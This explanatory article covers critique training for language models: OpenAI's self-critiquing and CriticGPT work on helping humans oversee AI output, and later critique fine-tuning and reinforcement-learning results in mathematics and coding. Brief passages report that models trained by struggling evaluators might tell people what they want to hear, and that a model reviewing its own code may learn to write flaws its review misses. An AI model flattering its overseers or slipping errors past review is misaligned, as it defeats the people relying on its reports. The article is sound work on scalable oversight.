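# Critique training as a way to improve mathematical and coding ability in language models

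## Critic models and why they were built

A critic model is a language model trained to write critiques, which assess a proposed solution and usually end in a verdict of right or wrong. Researchers at OpenAI promoted critics as safety research, because a list of possible faults lets a person check work that they could not check alone. Later experiments found that training a model to judge solutions in mathematics or programming, besides helping people supervise AI, often makes the model better at solving the problems itself. In some experiments, it became better than a model trained to copy correct answers. These experiments used small open models, mostly of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are far smaller than the leading companies' systems.

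### Solvers, critics and how they learn

Every language model starts as a base model, trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A base model has learned a good deal of mathematics and code but produces it unreliably on request, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to reproduce example answers to questions, written by people or by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts, and an automatic check, such as a reference answer or a set of test cases, marks each one. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

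For the many tasks whose results can't be checked automatically, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several responses to the same request. Developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

A model is called a solver when it produces solutions. In reinforcement learning, "critic" is an older term for a value network, which estimates future reward as a number. A value network writes no text and is unrelated to critic models.

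Critiques can enter training in several ways. A developer can train a separate critic whose comments go to a person or another model. A developer can also train the solver itself to write critiques, then test it on ordinary problems where there is nothing to criticise. Or the solver can receive critiques of its attempts and learn to act on them. "Critique training" covers any training in which the model's own output is a critique or verdict, so it includes the first two ways but not the third. The second is puzzling because it is less obvious why a solver would improve by writing comments on somebody else's work than by reading good comments on its own.

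### Scalable oversight

RLHF is limited by how well people can judge the model outputs they compare. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI gave finding every flaw in a large codebase or scientific paper as an example of a difficult evaluation task, and warned that models trained by people who struggle with such tasks might learn to tell them what they want to hear. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a research team for controlling AI much smarter than people, described the idea as using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems.

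The case for critic models rests on the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) included a logic puzzle among the test tasks in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. The solver must set nine variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Finding such a setting may take a long search, but a critic can show that a proposed setting is wrong by naming one clause that fails, which anyone can quickly confirm.

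They also drew an analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much computation they need. They compared the human to a computer with limited time and the model to one without limits.

- If people train a model by demonstration, it can learn only problems that people can solve themselves. These correspond to the class P, problems with a quick method of solution.
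- If people only evaluate the model's answers, it can reach problems whose answers are quick to check, the class NP. The hope that this is a real gain matches the hypothesis that NP is larger than P.
- If people have a critic, they no longer need to check the whole answer. They need only recognise a valid criticism when they see one. The model then looks for an answer *a* to question *q* that survives every critique *c*: ∃*a* ∀*c* ¬*V*(*q*, *a*, *c*), where *V* means that a person would accept the critique as valid. Problems of this form belong to a class one level above NP, and a critic of critics would add another level.

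A critique is not always easier to judge than the answer it addresses. Saunders and colleagues gave the example of a plan to solve climate change, where checking raises hard economic questions that lead to forecasts no easier to check than the plan. They also noted that people may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a good critique of a poor one.

If checking solutions is easier than producing them, one might expect a model to learn to check them without getting better at producing them. That expectation makes any improvement in math or coding from critique training harder to explain.

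### Self-critiquing models

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tried the idea on summaries. Each task asked for a summary of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Contractors wrote over 6,000 such questions and summaries to answer them. In later rounds they criticised model-written summaries, judged whether the model's own critiques were helpful, and revised summaries using the critiques. The researchers then fine-tuned one model on all of these tasks, making it both solver and critic. They wanted the critic to have the same abilities as the solver, so that it could also find any mistake the solver could in some sense recognise. Their main question was how much the model helped people.

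In the main experiment, contractors listed as many faults as they could find in a summary of a long passage. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, sorted by its estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt, edit or ignore them. The assisted group found about 50% more faults and took hardly any longer.

People might have been accepting whatever critiques they were shown. To test this, the researchers had contractors write misleading summaries and record the flaw hidden in each. Contractors without help found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, and those with help found it 45% of the time. The writers of the misleading summaries also judged a similar share of critiques valid in the assisted group (71%) and the unassisted one (73%), so the extra faults were mostly as real as the others. The evidence is weaker for work beyond human judgment, the case that motivated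 the research. OpenAI acknowledged in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), its own account of the paper, that a person can evaluate one of these summaries in about ten minutes.

The models could also revise their own summaries using their own critiques, though only the larger models benefited. These critiques improved individual summaries but did not change the model itself. Writing several revisions without any critique and keeping the best appeared to work better for the same effort.

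Saunders and colleagues' comparison of three abilities is more useful for the later debate. The abilities are generating answers (G), discriminating good answers from bad (D) and critiquing them (C), and each is measured on the same scale, by the quality of the answers it leads to. G is the average quality of a single answer. For D, the model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates less likely to contain a flaw. For C, the model writes two answers and a critique of each, a human judges how valid and severe the critiques are, and the answer that fares better is kept. One of the measures is how often the chosen answer beats one picked at random from the candidates, counting a tie as half a win. On that measure G is 0.5 by definition, and neither D nor C can exceed 1 − 1/(2*N*) with *N* candidates, or 0.75 with two.

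D and C both beat G, except on tasks the models could not do at all. D also beat C on summaries and on the logic puzzle, and on summaries the margin was about the same across model sizes. C beat D on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions, probably because an outside judge checks the critiques in C, while D relies on the model alone. Saunders and colleagues took the summary result to mean that models can detect flaws that they do not or cannot put into words, and they wanted future training to close that gap.

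The gap between G and D is more relevant to the puzzle. If a model can pick the better of two of its own answers, it has some ability that it does not use when writing a single answer. Training it to judge answers might help it use that ability when writing them. The 2022 measurements cannot show whether this happens, because they involved choosing among finished answers without retraining the solver.

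### CriticGPT

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) moved from critiquing summaries to critiquing code, and from training by imitation to RLHF. Its critic, CriticGPT, was from the same family as GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT. Given a question and code written to answer it, CriticGPT quoted lines of the code and commented on them.

Training a critic on ordinary ChatGPT answers works badly because many answers contain no serious bug, and when the bug is unknown, contractors often disagree about which critique is better. So contractors inserted subtle bugs into working ChatGPT code and described each one as if they had caught it in review. They tested the bugs on an existing critic and aimed for ones it missed at least once in three attempts. Each contractor then ranked several critiques of the code they had altered, knowing what a good critique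 should mention. These rankings were used to train a reward model, which was then used to train CriticGPT. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

The team tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on natural ones, which ChatGPT had made by itself and a contractor had already noticed. Human reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience wrote critiques for comparison, spending around fifty minutes on each. On planted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

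The 63% preference for CriticGPT on natural bugs refers to two different comparisons. The paper's abstract compares CriticGPT's critiques with human ones (62.8%), while OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), compares them with critiques from ordinary ChatGPT (62.7%). Both figures are correct. Natural bugs were the less favorable test for CriticGPT, partly because a person had already spotted each one, so they were easier for people to find.

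CriticGPT also invented problems. The more claims a critique makes, the likelier it is to include the real bug, and the likelier it is to include a false alarm or a pointless quibble. McAleese and colleagues turned this into a setting they could adjust. For each piece of code they generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model score + *b* × number of passages commented on,

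where *b* sets how much length counts. A larger *b* catches more bugs and produces more false alarms. People working together with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required a separate and very expensive round of RLHF for each one.

One unsuccessful experiment used tasks closer to the mathematics and programming problems of the later work. The team collected pairs of solutions to hard competition problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and asked contractors to pick the correct one within twenty minutes. An early critic the size of GPT-4 did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspected that a single critique could not compete with the many attempts the solver had needed to find a passing solution.

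### What OpenAI released, and the case for publishing

Research on self-correction tries to get better answers out of a model, whereas McAleese and colleagues wrote that the aim of scalable oversight is "not to improve the capability of the base model" but to make a human judge more accurate. They also said that the ultimate goal of better judging was to train "better and safer" models, and they counted less buggy code among the practical benefits. They therefore did intend to improve ChatGPT, but by making human judgments of its output more accurate. They did not compare a ChatGPT trained with critic assistance to one trained without it, again because of the cost.

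They published the method in detail, including the search settings and the form contractors used to rate critiques. They did not release the dataset because it came from real data used to train the production version of ChatGPT. Neither the paper nor the announcement mentions a release of the model's weights, the parameters needed to run it. Two years earlier, Saunders and colleagues had released their training data, including tens of thousands of human-written critiques, revisions and ratings.

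In the announcement, OpenAI also said it was starting to build models like CriticGPT into its RLHF labelling to help its human trainers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) later wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but had been designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for deployment. Its successor can run programs and reviews code with access to the whole project. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Rather than using a separate critic, OpenAI now has the same model write and review code as different tasks. In a talk on this work, Trębacz, who had also worked on CriticGPT, warned that the model may learn to write code with flaws that its own review fails to catch.

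Meanwhile, OpenAI had said in its Charter, a statement of principles, that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing but make sharing safety research more important. In 2022 it committed to sharing alignment research openly "when it's safe to do so", and said it wanted every developer of highly capable AI to use the best alignment techniques available. The team it announced in 2023, which later produced CriticGPT, planned to share its results broadly and help make other companies' models safe. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five newer principles for the company, none of which concerns publishing research. However, in *Hello World*, the opening post of its alignment research blog, OpenAI said it wanted to share more of that work and to share it earlier.

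The publishing policy and the stated purpose of CriticGPT together lead to the claim at issue, that critic research is safety work because it helps people supervise AI, so a company can publish it while keeping its methods for building more capable models private. McAleese and colleagues considered one possible harm, that attackers could use a strong bug-finder to break into software, and judged CriticGPT too weak for this to matter. A model that is better at solving problems poses a different kind of risk, and the importance of that risk depends first on how much learning to criticise improves a model's problem-solving.

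## Fine-tuning on critiques in mathematics

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) tested whether learning to write critiques makes a model better at solving mathematics problems. They trained base models to reproduce critiques written by a stronger model, then gave them ordinary problems to solve. The models improved, on average by more than models trained on correct answers.

The researchers drew on how people learn, arguing that students who examine a solution and correct it understand more than students who copy one. They also saw a practical problem with SFT, which trains a model to imitate example answers. It greatly improved older base models, but it helped little and sometimes did harm on newer ones such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which had already been trained on an enormous amount of mathematical text.

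### From imitation to critique

Critique fine-tuning (CFT) uses the same procedure as SFT, but with a different input and target. Write *x* for a problem, *y\** for a solution to imitate, *y* for a solution that may be wrong, and *c* for a critique of *y*. SFT looks for parameters *θ* that maximise

log *P*(*y\** | *x*; *θ*),

the log-probability of the solution given the problem. CFT instead maximises

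log *P*(*c* | *x*, *y*; *θ*),

the log-probability of the critique given the problem and the doubtful solution together. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so this quantity is a sum over the tokens of the critique:

log *P*(*c* | *x*, *y*; *θ*) = Σₜ log *P*(*c*ₜ | *x*, *y*, *c*₁, …, *c*ₜ₋₁; *θ*).

The model therefore learns from every word of the explanation as well as from the final verdict. The solution *y* is only input, and the objective does not reward the model for reproducing it, so a wrong solution does not directly train the model to make the same errors.

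In one example problem, the pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area times the cube of the wind's speed. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. What wind speed gives 32 pounds on 4 square feet?

The rule is *P* = *kAV*³. The first measurement gives 4 = *k* × 2 × 512, so *k* = 1/256. Then 32 = (1/256) × 4 × *V*³, so *V*³ = 2,048 and the speed is about 12.7 miles per hour. A solution that squares the speed instead of cubing it gets 4 = *k* × 2 × 64, so *k* = 1/32 and *V*² = 256. The resulting speed is exactly 16 miles per hour, and the mistake is easy to miss because the answer is a whole number.

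| | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | The problem | The correct solution, ending in 12.7 mph |
| CFT | The problem and the solution that ends in 16 mph | A critique: the pressure depends on the cube of the speed, but the solution squares it; with the cube, *k* is 1/256 and the speed is about 12.7 mph; conclusion: wrong |
| Test, for both | A new problem | None: the model writes a solution |

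At test time, the CFT model solves each problem directly, with no candidate solution to criticise and no critique step. Adding a step in which the model reviewed its own answer lowered its scores. The sample outputs on Wang and colleagues' project page look like ordinary solutions. In one problem, a leaking bucket starts with 2 gallons of milk and keeps two-thirds of its contents over each of three miles. The CFT model multiplied by two-thirds three times and correctly answered 16/27 of a gallon. The base model set up the same product but miscalculated it as 8/27.

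### 50,000 critiques

The data came from WebInstruct, a collection of questions and answers from educational and quiz websites. About 65% of it is mathematics, and the rest ranges from physics to business. Other language models had extracted and tidied the answers, and nobody had checked them. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 items and had GPT-4o, a much stronger model from OpenAI, write a brief critique of each answer, ending with a verdict on whether it was correct. One answer about cell division said that mitosis produces eggs and sperm. GPT-4o approved the rest of the answer but pointed out that meiosis produces them, and concluded that the answer was wrong.

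GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct, but elsewhere in the paper Wang and colleagues say that more than half the answers from the same source are wrong. Either way, the training data contained a fairly even mix of correct and incorrect solutions.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base models by imitation on three other sets of 50,000 items:

- **Raw answers:** the original WebInstruct answers, with their errors.
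- **Verified answers:** WebInstruct answers that GPT-4o had judged correct.
- **GPT-4o answers:** GPT-4o's own answers to the original 50,000 questions.

Training on GPT-4o's answers is the fairest comparison with CFT because the questions and the teacher are the same, and the only difference is that the teacher wrote answers rather than critiques. The verified set had to draw on other questions because GPT-4o had rejected so many of the original answers.

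All three base models had 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B specialise in mathematics, while Qwen2.5-7B is a general model. Each training run made one pass through its data in batches of 512 examples, which took about 100 updates. The tests were GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (high-school competition problems), Minerva-Math (problems up to undergraduate level), OlympiadBench, and two American competitions, AMC23 and AIME24. The table gives the average percentage correct across the six tests.

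| Base model | Before training | Best SFT | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 24.0 (GPT-4o answers) | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 38.2 (verified answers) | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 50.4 (GPT-4o answers) | 57.1 |

Critique training contrasts most sharply with training models to imitate the raw answers, which lowered the average scores of all three models. Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from 37.4 to 20.2 with imitation, but rose to 48.6 when the model was trained on critiques of the same kind of faulty answers.

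CFT's lead is partly due to how little imitation helped. Qwen2.5-7B gained less than a point from training on verified answers and lost a little from training on GPT-4o's, scoring 36.8. Wang and colleagues also used the same training settings for every method, and those settings may not have suited each one equally well. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that changing the settings moved an SFT baseline's average on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 5.5 points, compared with CFT's lead of 6.7 points on the same base model. That baseline used different data and tests.

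CFT's lead over fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers also varies a lot between tests. On GSM8K, where there was little room to improve, CFT lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score slightly, from 91.6 to 90.9. On Minerva-Math, CFT raised the score from 13.6 to 42.3, while fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers raised it only to 25.7. That test accounts for about two-fifths of CFT's overall lead.

### How precise the scores are

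AIME24 has only 30 questions and AMC23 has 40, but each counts as much in the average as tests with hundreds or thousands. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with CFT scored 20.0 on AIME24, which is six correct answers, one more than the model that imitated verified answers (16.7). The CFT model solved two more problems on each of these two tests than the model that imitated GPT-4o's answers, and those four problems account for about 2 of the 6.7 points between the two models' averages. The paper gives one score for each model and no repeated training runs, so it doesn't show how much scores vary by chance.

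Another weakness is that Wang and colleagues saved versions of each model during training and kept the one that scored highest on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. They then reported scores on MATH and, in one comparison, on MATH-500 itself. Choosing a model by its score on a test tends to inflate that score. They chose the SFT models in the same way, so this probably affects the absolute scores more than the gaps between methods.

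The main results also depend on how the answers were generated. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and the main scores match those at temperature zero, where the model always chooses the most likely word. At a temperature of 0.6, the CFT model's score fell from 80.2 to 75.2 on MATH and from 42.3 to 34.1 on Minerva-Math. Wang and colleagues did not report the SFT models' scores at that temperature, so it's unclear whether the gap between the CFT and SFT models would have narrowed.

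These problems make the exact size of CFT's lead uncertain, especially on the competition tests. They matter less for the result on MATH, where CFT beat fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers by 7 points over thousands of questions.

### Changing the teacher, the solutions and the mix

Wang and colleagues varied the recipe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B to see which parts mattered. The table shows their results on the same six-test average as before, with two imitation results for comparison.

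| Training data | Average |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o critiques of WebInstruct answers (standard CFT) | 57.1 |
| Only short critiques | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o critiques of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own solutions | 55.1 |
| Standard CFT data mixed with 50,000 AceMath answers | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini critiques | 52.0 |
| Standard CFT, then 50,000 AceMath answers | 51.6 |
| GPT-4o answers (SFT) | 50.4 |
| 50,000 AceMath answers (SFT) | 49.7 |

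Critiques tend to be longer than answers, so CFT might have done better simply because it gave the model more text to learn from. The short critiques test this, because Wang and colleagues matched them to the length of ordinary SFT data. The model trained on them scored about 2 points lower than with the longer critiques, but still almost 5 points higher than with GPT-4o's answers.

The choice of teacher made more difference. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini lowered the score by 5 points. Wang and colleagues compared the result with the 40.4 of the model that imitated verified answers, which strongly favors the weaker teacher. Training on GPT-4o's own answers is a stronger baseline, and training on the weaker teacher's critiques beat it by only 1.6 points. The better teacher added nearly as much as the switch from answers to critiques did.

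The source of the solutions mattered less. Critiques of the base model's own attempts worked almost as well as critiques of WebInstruct answers, and most of the difference was on Minerva-Math.

Adding worked solutions to critique training lowered the average score. Mixing the critiques with some of AceMath, a large, carefully prepared set of mathematical solutions, lowered it by 2.3 points. Training on AceMath after CFT lowered it by 5.5 points, most of the way down to the score for AceMath alone. Wang and colleagues suggested that learning to imitate and learning to critique may conflict. Their result is at least evidence against using critiques to supplement an ordinary set of worked solutions.

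They also repeated the comparison on MetaMathQA and NuminaMath, two sets of mathematics problems with solutions.

| Dataset | SFT on its original answers | CFT |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMathQA | 37.5 | 53.3 |
| NuminaMath | 47.3 | 53.2 |
| WebInstruct | 35.1 | 57.1 |

CFT did best when trained on WebInstruct, the dataset where imitating the original answers gave the worst results, and Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that CFT can use imperfect solutions. But the SFT models learned from the original answers, while the CFT models learned from text written by GPT-4o. On WebInstruct, CFT beats SFT by 22 points, and training the SFT model on GPT-4o's answers instead closes 15 of them. There is no such control for MetaMathQA or NuminaMath, so the gaps on those datasets probably overstate what critiques add.

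Wang and colleagues inspected 50 of the critiques by hand and found faults in roughly 20%. Some rejected correct work, some missed errors, and some gave vague explanations. In one case, a solution to a quadratic equation changed √213 to √4191 while simplifying a fraction. GPT-4o justified the step by multiplying by √19.67, a number with no basis in the problem, and marked the answer correct. The method evidently tolerates some bad critiques, but Wang and colleagues thought cleaner data could improve it. The 5-point drop with the weaker teacher also suggests that better critiques would help.

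### Against reinforcement learning and larger datasets

CFT also used much less compute than SimpleRL, an open reproduction of the reinforcement learning behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Both start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but SimpleRL's training took 1,152 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, while CFT's took 8. CFT averaged 50.2 on five tests, compared with 48.9 for the SimpleRL version trained by reinforcement learning alone and 50.9 for the version that first learned from example answers.

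The 8 hours do not include the compute GPT-4o used to write 50,000 critiques. The version trained by reinforcement learning alone learned from its own attempts at about 8,000 problems, so CFT's advantage in compute depends on having a stronger model to learn from. The largest difference in scores was on AIME24, where the model trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 33.3 and CFT scored 20.0. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of a 30-question test. By the same reasoning, CFT's 5-point advantage on AMC23, a difference of two problems, is also weak evidence.

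The CFT model also outscored, on average, models that had learned from far more examples. It averaged 48.1 on seven tests of mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had fine-tuned from the same base model on 2.5 million examples, averaged 44.6, and an AceMath model fine-tuned on 2.3 million examples averaged 43.0. Both still scored about 3 points higher than the CFT model on MATH. The CFT model did better mainly on broader tests, such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which may be partly because WebInstruct covers a wider range of subjects.

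### Results from other groups

In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models to read a critique of a flawed answer and write a better answer, without learning to write critiques. They also tested the CFT model released by Wang, Yue and Chen, which averaged 48.9 on five tests, compared with 27.8 for its base model. The CFT model's score is close to the 50.2 that the original paper reported on the same tests.

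Results were weaker when Kapusuzoglu and colleagues did the training themselves on a different model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, the model scored 41.3 on five mathematics tests.

| Training text | Average in mathematics |
|---|---|
| Answers by Llama-3.3-70B | 43.7 |
| Critiques by GPT-4o | 43.5 |
| Critiques by Llama-3.3-70B | 41.5 |

With the same Llama teacher, training on answers beat training on critiques by about 2 points. With questions from MetaMathQA, critiques did better, scoring 45.5 against 43.4 for answers. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CFT with critiques from an open 32-billion-parameter model gave five scores that average 42.2, although the paper reports an average of 46.9. An average of 42.2 is a large gain over 27.8 but well below the result with GPT-4o's critiques.

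Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also found that training on GPT-4o's critiques lowered the Llama model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 76.9 to 55.6. They attributed the drop to the training objective, since a model that practises writing critiques drifts away from the format of ordinary answers. Wang, Yue and Chen had seen a small rise on the same kind of test, but they had started from a base model that was poor at following instructions. The Llama model had already learned to follow them, so its score had further to fall.

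*Critique-GRPO* (2025) includes CFT among its baselines, with a smaller training set of 4,000 problems and eight tests of mathematics and science. CFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 32.0 to 34.8, while SFT raised it to 33.0. SFT did better on Qwen3-8B, a newer model that reasons at length before it answers, raising its score from 53.2 to 56.3, while CFT raised it to 54.2.

These results may understate how well CFT works, because researchers have less reason to tune a method they use as a baseline than its inventors do. The original paper may understate how well SFT works for the same reason. The tests confirm a large gain over the base model for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they give much less support to the broader claim that critiques teach a model more than answers do.

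### One problem, 600 critiques

Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning on a single problem could greatly improve a model's mathematics, which suggested that base models have a lot of ability that a little training can bring out. In June 2025, Yubo Wang and Wenhu Chen returned to critique fine-tuning with new co-authors and asked whether training on critiques of one problem could do the same with less compute (Wang, Nie and colleagues, *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*).

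Their main training problem was the one about wind on a sail. Ten open models each wrote 10 solutions to it. Seven stronger models from OpenAI and Anthropic then each critiqued all 100 solutions, checking every step and supplying a correct solution where they found a mistake. The researchers removed 43 of the 700 critiques for being wrong or inconsistent, dropped the longest and shortest, and cut the rest to 600.

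The filter was not perfect. In the training example printed in the paper, a solution correctly reaches *V*³ = 2,048 but then gives the cube root as 12. The cube of 12 is 1,728, and putting 12 back into the formula gives a pressure of 27 pounds. The teacher's critique makes this substitution but gives the result as 32 and labels the solution completely correct.

The researchers compared CFT with imitation of 600 correct solutions that the same seven teachers had written for the same problem. The number of examples was also the same, which makes this a close control. They also ran SFT on a full set of 40,900 problems. They took the scores for reinforcement learning on one problem from the earlier research. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests.

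| Model | Before training | SFT, one problem | SFT, full set | RLVR, one problem | CFT, one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1 | 18.5 | 22.2 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 15.4 | 16.5 | 19.0 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 22.9 | 28.9 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 25.8 | – | 36.0 |

(The paper's text gives 25.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the full set, but the six scores in its table average 28.9.)

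Training on 600 critiques of solutions to one problem improved every model, while training on 600 solutions to that problem made every model worse. Critique fine-tuning (CFT) also beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the full set in all four cases. Its scores were within a few points of those from reinforcement learning on one problem, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Training the 7-billion-parameter model with CFT took about 5 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning needed more than 120 to reach a similar score on MATH-500.

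The gain was far smaller outside the Qwen family. Llama improved by 4.2 points, compared with 14.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This difference fits the idea that the training mostly brings out abilities a model already has.

The 14.9-point gain depends on the base model's starting score. Wang and colleagues tested the base models with the same prompt as the trained ones, and they also listed scores from an independent, more thorough evaluation. In that evaluation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 32.2 before training instead of 27.3, which reduces its gain to 10.0 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's gain falls from 11.7 to 7.8. About a third of each reported gain could therefore come from underestimating the base model.

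In other respects the measurements were better than in the first CFT paper. The researchers ran the small competition tests 32 times and averaged the results, which removes most of the luck in generating answers, although 30 problems are still a narrow sample of mathematics. They also used 500 MATH problems that were not in MATH-500 to choose among saved versions of a model. The claim to have used only one problem therefore needs qualification, because the researchers needed those 500 to decide when to stop training.

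Stopping training at the right time probably matters. With 600 critiques and batches of 512, each update uses nearly the whole set, so after 20 updates the model has trained on each critique about 17 times. The researchers tracked the model's answers to one test problem during training. The problem was to find the average of the two smallest positive solutions of 14*u* ≡ 46 (mod 100), which are 39 and 89, so the answer is 64. The base model answered 56. After 20 updates the model answered correctly. After 50 it was still correct, but it ended its answer with "Conclusion: right", the verdict from its training data, though it had no solution to judge. On their project page, Wang and colleagues describe this as some overfitting to the critiques.

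#### Which problem, and whose solutions

The researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three other problems. To estimate difficulty, they had another model grade 100 attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B at each problem, with a maximum score of 100.

| Training problem | Difficulty grade (higher is easier) | Average after CFT |
|---|---|---|
| Wind on a sail | 49 | 42.2 |
| Common divisors of 9,240 and 13,860 | 93 | 37.9 |
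| A circle through three points | 83 | 38.7 |
| The 2,023rd derivative of *xeˣ* | 10 | 36.3 |
| All four together | 58.8 (average) | 40.1 |

Training worked with every problem, and worked best with the one of medium difficulty. Wang and colleagues reasoned that such a problem produces a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, which leaves more to critique. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single problem of medium difficulty. The difficulty grades also came from the student model's attempts, while the solutions in the training data came from ten other models, most of them stronger.

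Variety among the solutions also helped. The average was 42.2 when the 100 solutions came from a mixture of ten models, but 37.6 or 38.7 when they all came from one model, depending on which model it was.

The method also worked on logic puzzles. The researchers took three tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tests, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques for one problem from each in turn. On questions about cause and effect, its accuracy rose from 24.0% to 41.5%, compared with 27.5% after imitation. On calculations with dates and times, it rose from 2.5% to 14.0%, compared with 5.0%. On sentences with ambiguous references, it rose from 5.0% to 24.2% after training on such a sentence, and to 28.3% after training on the date-and-time problem instead. That difference is only about five questions out of 120, but the unrelated problem worked at least as well as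 the related one, so the model can't have gained mainly by learning about the task.

All of these models were fairly weak at reasoning before training. In the conference version of their paper, published in November 2025, Wang and colleagues reported mixed results on models that already reasoned well. They concluded that the method works best on models with little previous fine-tuning.

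## Rewarding correct judgments in code and mathematics

Critique fine-tuning depends on a stronger model to write the critiques. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes its own critiques, and the training software checks only whether the verdict at the end of each one is right.

Verdicts are easy to check automatically. If a program fails its test cases, or a mathematical answer differs from the reference answer, the correct verdict is "wrong". Developers can therefore use the same RLVR methods they use to train models to solve problems, changing only what the model reads and what earns the reward. But this reward carries much less information than a teacher's critique. The model has to discover what kind of checking leads to correct verdicts, and it can also earn the reward by luck. If right and wrong solutions are equally common, a random verdict is correct half the time,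 while a random guess at the answer to a competition problem is almost never correct.

Two studies, one in programming and one in mathematics, trained models on verdicts alone and reached opposite conclusions about whether that is enough to improve the models' problem solving.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Both studies used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of outputs, and each output *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ. GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group by calculating an advantage,

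*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* is the group's mean reward and *σ* is its standard deviation.

Suppose a model judges the same faulty program 8 times, calling it wrong 6 times and right twice. A correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each correct verdict has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58, and each incorrect one has (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73. Training makes every token of the 6 outputs with correct verdicts more likely and every token of the other 2 less likely, in proportion to these advantages. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the 2 incorrect verdicts together count as much as the 6 correct ones.

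GRPO gives a correct verdict more weight when correct verdicts are rare. If only 1 of the 8 verdicts is correct, its advantage is +2.65, and each of the 7 mistakes gets −0.38. The model learns only from solutions that it judges inconsistently, because if all 8 verdicts are correct or all 8 are incorrect, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

A further rule keeps one batch from changing the model too much. Write *ρ* for the probability of a token under the updated model, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the output. For each token, GRPO maximises

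min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*₁, 1 + *ε*₂) *A*),

where "clip" holds *ρ* between the two limits. With limits of 0.8 and 1.3, a token in a successful output gains nothing more once it has become 30% likelier. A token in a failed output gains nothing more from becoming less likely once its probability has fallen by 20%.

Because GRPO compares outputs within a group, it doesn't need a value network, which saves the cost of training a second model.

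The advantage applies to the whole output, including the reasoning before the verdict. If a model reaches correct verdicts by tracing a program line by line or redoing a calculation, training reinforces those habits, which could also be used to solve problems.

### Critique-Coder

In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for correct verdicts on computer programs, and called the method critique reinforcement learning (CRL). The team includes Yubo Wang and Wenhu Chen, who developed critique fine-tuning, and presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in "thinking" mode, in which the models reason at length before answering.

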